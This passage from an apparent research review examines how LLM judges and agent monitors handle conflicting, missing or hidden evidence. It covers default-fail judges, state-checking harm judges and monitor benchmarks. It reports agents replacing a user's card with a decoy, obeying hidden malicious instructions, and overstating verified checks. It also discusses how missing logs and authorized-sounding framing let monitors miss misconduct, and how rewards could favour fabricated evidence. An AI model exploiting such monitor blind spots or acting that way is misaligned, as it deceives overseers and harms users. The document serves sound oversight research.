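To test whether the judges had failed to notice the conflicts, Xu showed each one the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized 29 of the 44 conflicts it had overridden, and Claude Sonnet 5 recognized 28 of 45. On clear claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

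The other two judges failed a check that Xu had set in advance, because they identified only slightly more than half of the conflicts they had themselves labelled "conflicting". For the two judges that passed, the information was available but didn't change the verdict. A direct question may have led them to detect the conflict for the first time, so this doesn't prove that they had detected it while judging and disregarded it.

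### Remedies that fell short

Xu tried several remedies on the original panel. Each one that reduced overrides also reduced the share of clear claims that the panel judged correctly.

| Method | Chose a direction on conflicting claims | Clear claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No "conflicting" label | 88.7% | 95% |
| Four labels, majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge votes for it | 10.0% | 67% |
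| Confidence threshold of 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Separate check for conflict | 10.0% | 65% |
| Separate check and threshold of 0.90 | 6.0% | 56% |

Adding the fourth label made by far the biggest difference, but majority voting then lost some of the benefit. In 13 of the 27 overrides with a complete set of votes, two judges outvoted one that had declined to choose a direction. One example was the claim that waving the British flag leads to arrest for breach of the peace. The evidence contained a general rule against the claim and a qualification about Northern Ireland, and only one judge gave weight to the qualification.

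The separate check used Claude Haiku 4.5, also one of the panel's three judges, to split each claim into parts and look for mixed evidence on each. It flagged 13 of the 28 overrides but also 21 of the 100 clear claims. In one false alarm, the evidence strongly supported the claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, but the check found mixed evidence on a minor detail.

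Xu also asked the four newer judges to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. This reduced overrides for three of them. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 overrides but added 11 false reports of conflict on clear claims. Much of the improvement therefore came from using the conflict label more freely. Even after listing the opposing evidence, each judge chose a direction on at least 18% of the conflicting claims.

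### What judges do when the evidence is gone

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested how judges handle insufficient evidence more directly, by removing the evidence. Judges read 300 AVeriTeC claims, first with the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims, then with only the passages for other claims. In the second condition, the judge should normally answer "not enough information".

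The study also tested a more elaborate procedure called a Tribunal. Some models propose quotations for or against the claim, and software checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor model then decides what each quotation establishes, without being told which side proposed it. If no quotation remains, the Tribunal abstains.

| System | Verdicts with evidence | Verdicts without evidence | Verdicts without evidence that matched the label |
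|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 9 billion parameters | 203 | 43 | 27 |
| Judge, 27 billion parameters | 146 | 21 | 17 |
| Tribunal, 9 billion throughout | 166 | 38 | 28 |
| Tribunal, 27-billion auditor | 149 | 25 | 19 |

Between 7% and 14% of the claims still received a verdict. Since 63–81% of those verdicts matched the benchmark's label, they weren't random guesses. The models may have memorized the facts, or some of the remaining passages may have been relevant after all.

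Requiring a quotation didn't prevent unsupported verdicts. For example, the smaller Tribunal judged the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals to be refuted, quoting the words "a prank website called React 365" from a passage about an unrelated story. The quotation was genuine but irrelevant, and the larger auditor rejected it.

The study is partly right to conclude that its models didn't separate sufficient from insufficient evidence and differed only in how readily they gave verdicts. The larger judge gave half as many verdicts without evidence as the smaller one, but it also gave 57 fewer with evidence and was right on 30 fewer claims overall. However, both judges gave far fewer verdicts without the evidence, so they were responding to it to some extent.

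### Abstentions imposed by a rule

A system can also abstain even when the evidence is sufficient and its judge has given a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* traced the evidence for 293 claims from the source to the final answer, using a 9-billion-parameter judge. In the setting where evidence was easy to find, the final answer was "not enough information" for 34 claims that should have been labelled "supported" or "refuted". For 33 of them, the judge had received all the evidence the annotators considered necessary.

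The judge abstained on 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but a validation rule replaced it with "not enough information". One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule found no supporting passage and discarded the verdict. The judge contradicted itself in this way five times, and the system would have reached the right answer each time by using the judge's assessments of the passages.

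Eight of the 18 came from a rule for claims about what somebody said. A second model call checked whether the evidence established the speaker, the statement and the date. Software triggered this check when it found a reporting verb, so the check also ran on "35% of revenue goes to states". Across the whole test, the rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the validation rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. But the rule about undeclared conflicts blocked only wrong verdicts, five in total. The researchers used these claims while developing the system, so the exact rates may not carry over to new claims. A developer who sees too many abstentions should still compare the judge's original verdicts with the final ones before retraining the judge.

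### An intact log can leave the question open

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) applies the second view to legal questions about AI agents, such as whether protected data left a company or whether a human could have intervened. A record *E* is enough to answer a question *D* if some procedure *f* gives the true answer, *f*(*E*), in every case the question covers. A summary that reads the same whether or not a theft occurred is not enough to establish whether one did.

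Suppose one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a merger, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read the documents and the second sent a message. There is a breach if information from the documents reached the desk. The log doesn't establish whether it did, even if cryptographic protection shows that nobody has altered the log.

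Janssen's criterion is that a record must contain two things to settle such a question:

- *Typing*, which places the recorded events in the relevant legal categories. Here, the record must identify the documents as confidential and the trading desk as a prohibited destination.
- The *relation* that the answer depends on. Here, the record must show whether the message drew on the documents.

For other questions, the relation may concern authority or time. For example, a record establishes that an agent had permission to act only if it shows that someone granted the permission and that it was still valid when the agent acted.

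The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically (Article 12) and to allow effective human oversight (Article 14). Janssen argues that a log could satisfy the first requirement without providing evidence of the second, because it might show everything the agent did but not whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop it. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for records of AI agents, similarly warns against assuming that the evidence is sufficient because a log exists.

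The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because the labels in a record may be false and some information may pass through channels that nobody logs. It is also nearly true by definition, since Janssen assumes a log without the relevant information and then shows that the log can't supply it. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if real records already contained both elements. A planned experiment would give expert panels a bare log, a log with information about where the data came from, or a fully typed record, but Janssen reports no results yet.

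Even so, the criterion gives a judge a useful procedure, which is to list the facts on which the verdict depends and look for each one in the record before deciding. How well models do this with agent records is a separate empirical question.

### Sufficiency is also a judgement

Reasonable people disagree about how much evidence is enough for a verdict. In the study that removed evidence, one claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller judge accepted this as support, while the larger one answered "not enough information". The annotators agreed with the smaller judge, but the larger one followed its instructions more literally.

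In another case, the annotators marked the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film as refuted by evidence that it is a science-fiction film. The judge abstained, which I would not count as a clear error, since a film can be both.

Annotators also disagree with each other. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed with a *kappa* of 0.619, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu had two reviewers independently label 20 claims using the same written rules, and they agreed on only 10, for a kappa of 0.349. One reviewer marked three claims as conflicts, and the other marked two different ones. Xu never completed the full audit. The override rates therefore measure departures from the benchmark's labels, and some overrides may have been defensible.

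A sufficiency score with a threshold needs calibration just as a confidence score does, as defenders of the confidence view can point out, but it measures something different. Xu tested how well various signals ranked overrides above the panel judges' other "supports" and "refutes" verdicts, using a measure on which 1 is perfect. Confidence alone scored 0.46, and adding information about the structure of the evidence raised this to 0.59. In question answering, Joren and colleagues found that combining sufficiency with confidence led to a 2–10% increase in the share of given answers that were correct. These results favour using both signals.

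Disagreement about the standard of proof is also a problem for the confidence view, because annotators must apply some standard when they label the calibration set. With typed labels, a developer can at least write down whether a report without names is enough to support a claim about named people, then test whether the judge follows that rule.

### Verdicts from memory

A judge may also ignore the record and rely on what it learned in training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by removing the sentences that a model had cited and asking for a new verdict. If accuracy is *a*₀ before the removal and *a*₁ after it, their measure of sensitivity to the evidence is

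1 − *a*₁/*a*₀.

The benchmark labeled every test claim true or false, so a model that switches to "not enough information" scores lower on accuracy and higher on sensitivity. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, sensitivity is 50%.

On the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity to removed evidence was 55% and Llama-3.1-8B's was 44%. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims with complete evidence raised Llama's accuracy from 83% to 96% but cut its sensitivity to 11%. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed that drop. When Deng and colleagues also trained the model to abstain on copies with the evidence removed, sensitivity rose to 99% and accuracy stayed at 96%. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been legitimate, because other sentences in a document can support the same claim. But the large difference between the two training methods suggests that developers can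 detect and reduce the problem.

Verdicts from memory can still be right. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, and a strict sufficiency rule would discard those answers. When a user only wants to know whether a well-known claim is true, the model's memory is useful evidence, and a confidence threshold may be the better test. But a judge that must report what the record establishes needs support from the record, even if its guess is correct.

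The objection is weaker for monitors. A model's training data may include facts about face masks, but it can't include whether an agent found the name of job abc123 in a query an hour ago. Without that evidence, the monitor can only judge by how agents usually behave. Most agent runs are harmless, so it will tend to pass the case, and missing misconduct is usually a worse error than raising a false alarm.

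## The view that a judge should fetch the evidence or fail the case

On this view, a judge that finds a gap in the record should try to fill it, and should fail the case if it can't. When a monitor answers "cannot tell" about job abc123, somebody still has to find out who created the job. If one query to the job scheduler would settle that, the monitor could have run the query itself. If the gap can't be filled, the case fails because the agent and its developer are asking others to trust the work and were in the best position to keep proof of it. Badshah and colleagues' system also searches the web for evidence, but it abstains if the search leaves the judge unsure.

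*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this burden of proof to agents that browse websites. In one example, an agent asked to report what the medical site WebMD says about burnout answered that WebMD recognizes it as a real medical condition. But the page it had reached was a list of search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and did not contain that statement. *EVIDENT* scores task success and evidence success separately, so an agent that answers correctly without having seen the required information on screen gets credit only for task success. Many of the tasks concern prices or availability, which change too often for an agent to rely on memory.

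### How an evidence-seeking judge works

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, use the term *Agent-as-a-Judge* for judges that carry out their own checks. An ordinary judge computes its verdict *ŷ* from the work *x* and the supplied context *C*:

*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*).

Evidence missing from *x* and *C* may be the state of an outside system, such as a file, a database or a live web page, or a fact the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. The judge can't reliably work out either by reasoning more about *x* and *C*.

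An evidence-seeking judge keeps a running state *s*, which starts with the work and any initial context. At each step *t* it chooses a check *a*ₜ, gets an observation *o*ₜ and updates its state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *u*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ).

After the last step *T*, it computes the verdict *ŷ* = *g*(*s*_T) from everything it has gathered. For job abc123, the monitor would first work out that the verdict depends on who created the job. It would then query the scheduler, record the owner's name and the query that returned it, compare the name with the agent's own session, and allow or block the deletion.

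*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) uses this kind of judge to help agents improve their own work. The judge records each finding with its source and marks requirements as satisfied, violated or unresolved. On a budget workbook, its first checks covered only labels and headers. A later version read the expense and revenue cells needed to check the totals. Without active checking, the agents' success rate fell from 37.0% to 34.3% on office workflows and from 49.5% to 46.0% on banking tasks. These differences are modest given that results varied by about two percentage points from run to run.

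Fetching evidence doesn't always help. You et al. compared small judges on benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers. On one of these, JudgeBench, the best evidence-seeking judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary judge scored 67.7%. But the two answers are fixed and often contain most of what the judge needs, so this is a weak test of fetching.

### The judge that reads the world

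Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested fetching evidence of harmful agent behaviour, using two judges with the same model and the same definitions of harm. The trajectory judge reads the task, the agent's tool calls and its final message. The state judge, which sees none of the agent's actions or messages, works out what would be true of the environment if harm had occurred, then checks with read-only tools.

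The table shows the share of confirmed harms that each judge caught, counting only runs where both gave a verdict. The last column counts a harm as caught if either judge flagged it.

| Environment | Harms | Trajectory judge | State judge | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| OS-Harm (computer use) | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |

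The gap is widest in the browser, probably because a logged click reveals little about its effect. In one run, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The log showed that the agent had written a card but not that the user's card was gone.

The extra coverage came with more false alarms. On 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms and the two judges together raised 15. The state judge gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs because it never observed the relevant evidence. Setia and colleagues count these as abstentions, so their judge fetches evidence but doesn't fail the case when it finds none.

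They also tried giving one judge both the trajectory and the tools. With an account of events already available, this judge investigated much less on the 150 OS-Harm runs, making 12.6 tool calls per run compared with 24.1 for the state judge. The abstract says that the combined judge missed more harm than the state judge, but the paper's recall figures don't support that overall. The combined judge caught slightly more harm on the file system (91% against 89%) and on OS-Harm (69% against 64%), and slightly less in the browser (91% against 95%), so it's unclear how investigating less affected accuracy.

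Withholding the agent's account also keeps the judge from being misled by how the actions are framed. When the researchers framed the same harmful actions as authorized, the trajectory judge's catches fell from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6. The state judge, which never reads the framing, caught all six both times. The sample is too small to establish the size of the effect.

### Evidence-grounded monitoring on AgentMonBench

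A judge can also have the evidence and misread it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether monitors can find consequential decisions in software projects and point to the evidence for them. It has three parts, with 100 examples each:

- *SpecGAP* deletes conditions from a task document. The monitor must find behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies.
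- *SilentSwap* makes five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but pass its existing tests. The monitor must find them.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor must identify the decision that the user should have had a chance to check.

Sun and colleagues also developed the *Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph* to organize the evidence. Ordinary software, with no model calls, splits the code or session history into pieces and records the source of each. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity, such as a request, the agent's action and its response, and links related groups. The monitor then reads this organized view.

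With the graph, all eight monitors more often cited a correct piece of evidence on FeedbackTrace, but the best still did so in only 61% of sessions. In a separate test on 50 sessions with a decision worth reporting and 50 without, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the first group but also falsely flagged 84% of the second. GLM-5.3 distinguished the two groups better, flagging 54% and 16% with the graph, compared with 46% and 36% without it.

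Better retrieval would fix only some of the failures. For the three monitors examined, 69–81% of failures on SpecGAP and SilentSwap occurred with the relevant code already in view. The figure was 100% on FeedbackTrace, but monitors there receive the session history from the start.

The researchers also added the graph to a review process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one case, four checks of an outside service passed, but only because the software had reused a stored response. Without the review, Codex reported that the checks had verified the service, whereas with the review it reported that the live connection remained unverified. The second report was more honest, but a judge that followed the fetching view would then have made a live request.

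### Evidence-First Agentic Verification

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a judge called Sauron that combines fetching with a default "fail". It grades an agent's work against a list of criteria and marks each one "met" or "unmet". In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has done so, and the judge must check 30 criteria. It works in six steps:

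1. **Plan.** A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short guide to the run. The guide can't serve as evidence.
2. **Search.** For each group, an investigator model queries the log and the final state of the environment, a small piece at a time. To check the Amazon total, it finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved.
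3. **Cite.** The investigator turns each finding into a claim and gives its exact source, such as a field in a file or an event in the log.
4. **Verify.** Software retrieves the source and, where possible, checks exact facts itself. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage. If the source is missing or doesn't support the claim, the investigator gets the claim back with a reason.
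5. **Decide.** The investigator proposes a verdict and cites verified claims. A final check accepts the verdict only if those claims support it. The two Amazon totals differ, so that criterion is unmet.
6. **Stop.** A group of four criteria gets up to 50 turns and 850,000 tokens by default. When a limit on turns, tokens or time is reached, the investigator has one last turn to decide from the evidence it has already verified. Any criterion still open becomes "unmet" with an *evidence-missing marker*.

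A search that returns nothing doesn't count as proof of absence. To establish that an agent never used a tool, Sauron checks every recorded tool call. This avoids part of the mistake that judges made with Shah and colleagues' incomplete index, but it still relies on a complete log.

Sanayei and colleagues compared five judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 runs by a personal assistant. The F1 score combines the share of a judge's "unmet" verdicts that are right with the share of unmet criteria it catches. A perfect score is 1.

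| Judge | Evidence available besides the agent's response | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Log and final state | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge (2024) | Log and final state | 0.52 | $235 |

The original Agent-as-a-Judge system, in the last row, could inspect both sources but still wrongly failed 1,093 criteria, about 60% of those the evaluated agent had met. Its designers built it for code-generation tasks, which may partly explain these errors.

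In a second test, the researchers planted faults in recorded runs. Sauron detected 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean cases. Gandalf, given the full log, detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%. In a further test, removing Sauron's access to the log cut its F1 by 0.15, while removing claim verification cut it by only 0.03. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the right evidence.

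Sauron also uses both the log and the environment, but without the loss of effort that Setia and colleagues saw in their combined judge. When the researchers gave the investigator the whole log, it took more turns. The rule that every verdict must cite verified evidence may keep it investigating, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### What the marker preserves

Suppose a judge fails each of two agents on 30 of 100 criteria. For the first agent, the judge has verified evidence against all 30. For the second, it has evidence against 5, and the other 25 carry the marker. With a plain "fail", both agents score 70%. If the judge's other verdicts are right, the marker shows that the second agent's true score could be from 70% to 95%.

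The developer can then send those 25 criteria to a reviewer, repair the logging, or repeat the check when a missing file turns up. A "fail" marked this way is an abstention with a default action attached. People can act on it immediately and still know which cases to reopen when they have more time.

Sanayei and colleagues say the marker applies only to criteria still open when the budget runs out, but they use it more widely in their prompt. There they forbid abstention and instruct the investigator to mark any criterion that the available evidence can't settle, with a note for human reviewers about what is missing. The note is useful because reviewers can't tell from the marker alone whether a log was lost, the criterion was vague, or the search ended too soon.

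Whether the default counts for or against the agent also depends on how the developer words each criterion. Some of Sauron's criteria describe bad behaviour, such as "the agent sent data outside the company", so "met" means the violation occurred. If such a criterion is still open at the end, the default of "unmet" clears the agent. A developer who wants missing evidence to count against the agent must instead write "the agent sent no data outside the company".

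### What fetching costs

Suppose a review costs 1, and a fetch costs 0.2 and settles 80% of cases. The remaining 20% go to review. The expected cost per case is

0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4,

compared with 1 for sending every case to review. More generally, if a fetch costs *f* and settles a share *s* of cases, the expected cost is *f* + (1 − *s*). This is below 1 whenever *s* is greater than *f*, so a fetch that costs 0.2 saves money if it settles more than 20% of cases.

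The comparison assumes that verdicts reached by fetching evidence are as reliable as reviews. Suppose 1% of the cases settled by fetching are missed misconduct, each with a loss of 100, as in the earlier monitoring example. That adds 0.8 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.8 and raises the total to 1.2, which is worse than reviewing everything.

Failing the unsettled cases can also be expensive. In the same example, a false alarm had a loss of 10. If the unsettled cases each have a 5% chance of misconduct, failing one has an expected loss of 9.5, and the total becomes

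0.2 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 2.1.

This is more than five times the cost of fetching and then reviewing the rest. The calculation supports fetching much more strongly than a default "fail". A default "fail" is easier to justify in a benchmark, where an agent may lose one point from a wrong verdict.

Fetching evidence can be cheap. Sauron cost about 12 cents per criterion with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3 cents with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, whose F1 was 0.91. Time can be a bigger obstacle. With a DeepSeek model, Setia and colleagues' state judge took about two and a half minutes per OS-Harm run. They suggest using it to find harms that a benchmark's automatic checks miss, so that developers can write better checks. They don't propose it as a live monitor.

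### Evidence that nobody recorded

Fetching works only if the evidence exists somewhere. In one of Setia and colleagues' runs, the agent deleted a document, and the state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. In another, a keylogger had not yet taken effect when the judge looked. Some harms, such as obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, left the environment unchanged, so the judge needed the log of the agent's actions.

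Defenders of fetching can reply that developers should keep more evidence. A snapshot from before the run would have revealed the deleted document, and Sauron can compare initial and final snapshots when both exist. Developers can also keep the original history alongside any summary, since Sheshanarayana and Goli's judges recovered most of their lost verdicts once the hidden material was restored. But this takes planning, and it can't help with a run that has already finished, where a judge may use up its whole budget looking for evidence that was never saved.

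Setia and colleagues instead suggest requiring a judge to tie each suspected harm to something specific it observed, and to abstain if it can't. They expect this to reduce false alarms but haven't tested it.

### Honest systems with poor logs

A default "fail" can punish an agent for something it didn't do. If the platform loses part of the log, an agent that did everything right fails along with one that hid evidence.

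Supporters reply that someone has to lose out when evidence is missing, and it should be the party that can prevent the gap. If unsupported work passes, developers have little reason to improve their logs. This argument is persuasive when a company tests its own agent on its own platform, but less so when a benchmark compares agents on different platforms, because the ranking would then partly measure the quality of the logging. If the benchmark separately reported failures marked as due to missing evidence, readers could see this effect.

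Sauron's results don't show how often this would happen. Only 2 of its 65 disagreements with the human labels came from running out of budget, and in both cases it marked a criterion as failed when the agent had met it. But those runs were in a simulated environment with detailed logs and full access to the final state. With poor logs, the default would apply much more often.

### A default "fail" as a training reward

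The problem is worse if the verdict is also a training reward. Suppose an honest run earns 1 when the judge can verify it and 0 when the evidence is missing. If evidence is missing 30% of the time, honest work earns 0.7 on average. If an agent can skip the work and fabricate evidence that passes 80% of the time, it earns 0.8 on average. Training would then favour fabrication, even though the judge never rewards a case without evidence.

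A developer could use the marker to exclude unresolved cases from training. In this example, the remaining honest runs would all earn 1, and fabrication would still earn 0.8. But an agent whose work had gone badly would then do better by leaving no evidence than by leaving evidence of failure.

Defenders can fairly say that a default "pass" would be worse, because it would reward an agent for just saying the job was done. A default "fail" also gives the agent a reason to leave proof that others can check. This helps when the agent controls what it records, but the agent learns nothing useful from failing because the platform lost the log.

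Sanayei and colleagues leave using Sauron as a training reward to future work. They warn that its results on planted faults don't show that it would withstand an agent trained to exploit it, and that text written by the agent can still mislead the model calls that check claims. The Claude Code classifier receives little such text, but an evidence-seeking judge often has to read it.

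## Whether monitors can tell a thin record from a harmless one

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's runs involve misconduct, and the platform drops some records at random. An empty record is then unrelated to what the agent did, so a calibrated monitor that receives one is still 99.5% confident that the run was harmless. With the earlier losses of 100 for a missed case, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, passing the run has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss for a review, so the monitor passes the run.

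Now suppose the record is complete and looks clean. If every harmless run leaves a clean record, and so does one in ten runs with misconduct, the probability of misconduct is

0.005 × 0.1 / (0.005 × 0.1 + 0.995) ≈ 0.05%.

The monitor passes this run too, but 10,000 passes on empty records would let through about 50 cases of misconduct, compared with about 5 for the same number of passes on full, clean records.

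The difference affects what the developer should do next. Fetching the full record would cut the expected loss on an empty-record case from 0.5 to 0.05. A fetch that adds a loss of 0.2 is therefore worthwhile, even though a review that adds a loss of 1 is not. With a full record, there is nothing left to fetch. If the monitor outputs only "pass" and a high confidence, the developer can't tell whether the record was empty or full.

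Calibration doesn't show whether a monitor can tell a thin record from a harmless one. A monitor that ignores every record and always reports a 0.5% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated if 0.5% of cases are harmful. Random loss of evidence is also the favourable case, because an empty record should look more suspicious if the agent can remove evidence deliberately.

### Hiding part of a known run

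To test whether judges notice missing evidence, researchers need runs where they know what is missing. Sheshanarayana and Goli created such runs by hiding steps. In these abstracted runs, a marker replaced the hidden steps, and the right answer stayed the same. The roughly 2,200 cases came from four benchmarks, in which judges decide whether a step was correct, whether tool use was safe, which of two runs was better, and whether an agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in tool results.

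Each model judged the runs under four protocols:

- **Direct:** the judge gives a verdict in one pass.
- **Sufficiency check:** the judge first decides whether the visible evidence is enough, and abstains if it isn't.
- **Request:** the judge may ask for the hidden steps but may not abstain.
- **Audit:** a second call re-examines the verdict from the sufficiency check, using the same evidence, and keeps or changes it.

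The table shows the effect of replacing several steps with a single high-level action. The first two columns are shares of the verdicts that each protocol got right on the whole run, and the last column is derived from the first two.

| Protocol | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Wrong, among verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8% | 0.7% | 15.9% |
| Sufficiency check | 10.6% | 24.0% | 13.9% |
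| Request | 17.5% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Audit | 9.4% | 39.9% | 15.6% |

The sufficiency check allowed a judge to give a verdict only if it also declared the evidence sufficient. This reduced wrong verdicts by a third, but mostly by reducing the number of verdicts, and the error rate among the remaining ones barely fell. About 14% of those verdicts were wrong, on runs that the same judge had got right when it could see everything. A judge's own statement that the evidence is sufficient is therefore weak assurance.

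With the sufficiency check, judges gave a verdict on 97.0% of whole runs but only 80.4% of abstracted ones. Direct judges gave one on more than 98% of both, but the printed prompt for direct judging defines only "pass" and "fail", so they had no obvious way to report a gap. A judge could also abstain more often just because it saw the marker, without working out whether the hidden steps mattered.

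### Which way the errors go

Two of the benchmarks, ATBench and AgentDojo, have verdicts that clearly mean "good" or "bad". On these, after the steps were hidden, direct judges passed 41.3% of the bad runs they had previously rejected, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had previously passed. With the sufficiency check, the figures were 29.4% and 4.7%, and with the audit, 24.8% and 5.4%.

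This asymmetry makes sense because evidence of misconduct is often in a few steps, and the run looks ordinary without them. Hiding steps from a harmless run doesn't make it look worse. The judges were prompted not to assume that an omitted part was good or bad, and the markers showed where the gaps were. A monitor that reads an ordinary summary may get no such warning, so it could well do worse. Judges that could request the hidden steps did so on only 37.4% of abstracted runs.

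On AgentDojo, merging steps made Gemini 3.7 Flash lose 6.4% of its correct verdicts under direct judging and 95.2% with the sufficiency check. Gemma 4 26B lost 8.7% and 10.0%, respectively. Gemini's larger loss may be the better result. To pass a run, the judge needed evidence that the agent had finished the task and done nothing unauthorized, and the hidden steps may have contained that evidence. Restoring those steps recovered 99.4% of the lost verdicts. If most of those losses were abstentions, as seems likely, Gemini had been giving direct verdicts on evidence it judged insufficient when asked. This resembles Xu's finding that some judges could recognize a conflict in the evidence they had just overridden.

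### Why the protocols' rates are hard to compare

Each failure rate covers only the runs that the protocol judged correctly with the full record, and the protocols judged different runs correctly. On AgentProcessBench, for example, Gemma 4 31B had a balanced accuracy (the share correct for each true label, averaged across labels) of 24.4% under direct judging and 64.4% with the sufficiency check. If a protocol judges only the easiest runs correctly, its verdicts may stay the same when steps are hidden because they never depended on those steps.

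Direct judging had the lowest overall failure rate in the study, but it isn't necessarily the most reliable protocol. A monitor that passes every run would have a failure rate of zero, because all its correct verdicts are passes and they stay passes whatever evidence is hidden.

The audit, which had the judge review the same evidence a second time, also changed verdicts for reasons other than missing evidence. On abstracted runs, it corrected 8.7% of the first verdicts that were wrong or missing but overturned 28.5% of the correct ones. Even on whole runs, it cut GPT-OSS-120B's balanced accuracy on AgentDojo from 75.1% to 56.4%.

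### How much of the loss comes from missing evidence

Restoring the hidden steps recovered most of the failures, but some would have recovered without them. Sheshanarayana and Goli checked this with two models on two benchmarks. After a failure, they asked the judge again with the same abstracted run, then with only the names and order of the hidden actions, and then with the exact hidden steps. The table shows the share of failures that recovered in each case.

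| Model and benchmark | Asked again | Action names restored | Everything restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentProcessBench | 22.5% | 42.8% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentProcessBench | 24.6% | 34.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ATBench | 33.1% | 53.9% | 81.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ATBench | 30.2% | 47.2% | 73.6% |

Between a fifth and a third of the failures disappeared when the judge tried again, even though the researchers had set the models to minimize randomness. Giving the judge the exact steps recovered a further 43 to 58 percentage points. So in these tests, missing evidence explains roughly half of the failures, and instability in the judge explains a good part of the rest. The action names alone helped somewhat, but most of what the judges needed was in the arguments and results.

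A second test varied how much evidence was missing. Hiding about 25% of the evidence in the selected part of the run made the judges lose 17–24% of their correct verdicts, and hiding 75% made them lose 21–31%. In each of the four combinations, tripling the hidden share added only 3 to 8 points to the loss, and the results for 50% didn't always fall in between. The amount of missing text is therefore a poor guide to how many correct verdicts are lost, because one missing line can decide a case and a long missing passage may contain nothing relevant.

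### A judge that sees only the reply

A judge that lacks evidence can also be too suspicious. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer support desk where an agent handles refund requests. A script produced 100 correct runs, and software made 300 faulty ones, each by changing one step in a correct run, so every faulty run had a correct original for comparison.

One judge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, received only the customer's request and the final reply. Its prompt stated that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of a failure, but it still flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs. A second judge used the same model but received every step and instructions to check each one.

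The table shows how often each judge flagged the faulty runs. The figures in brackets are *paired discrimination*, the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals, in percentage points.

| Fault | Reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds that leave the reply unchanged (200 runs) | 54.5% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Agent stops early and sends a holding message (50 runs) | 100% (+66) | 96% (+96) |
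| Reply contains an invented promise (50 runs) | 50% (+16) | 18% (+18) |

The faults in the top row, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, never show in the reply. The first judge therefore received exactly the same text for each faulty run and its original, and flagged both or neither. It flagged more than half of the faulty runs, but its flags depended on the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund, and none of the 50 clean runs where the agent had escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed order.

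In October, Mohammadi ran the same prompt on newer serving software. The judge now flagged 23 of the same 100 clean runs, and its catch rate on the four hidden kinds of fault fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero both times. A developer who tracked only the catch rate would have concluded that the monitor had become much worse, although it could not detect these faults in either run.

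Sheshanarayana and Goli's judges mostly passed thin records, while this judge flagged many of them. In both experiments, however, the verdicts depended on things like what usually happens or how the reply sounded, rather than on the missing facts. Neither lowering the false-alarm rate nor making the judge flag more readily would fix this. Mohammadi also tested an 8-billion-parameter judge that was given every step. It caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs.

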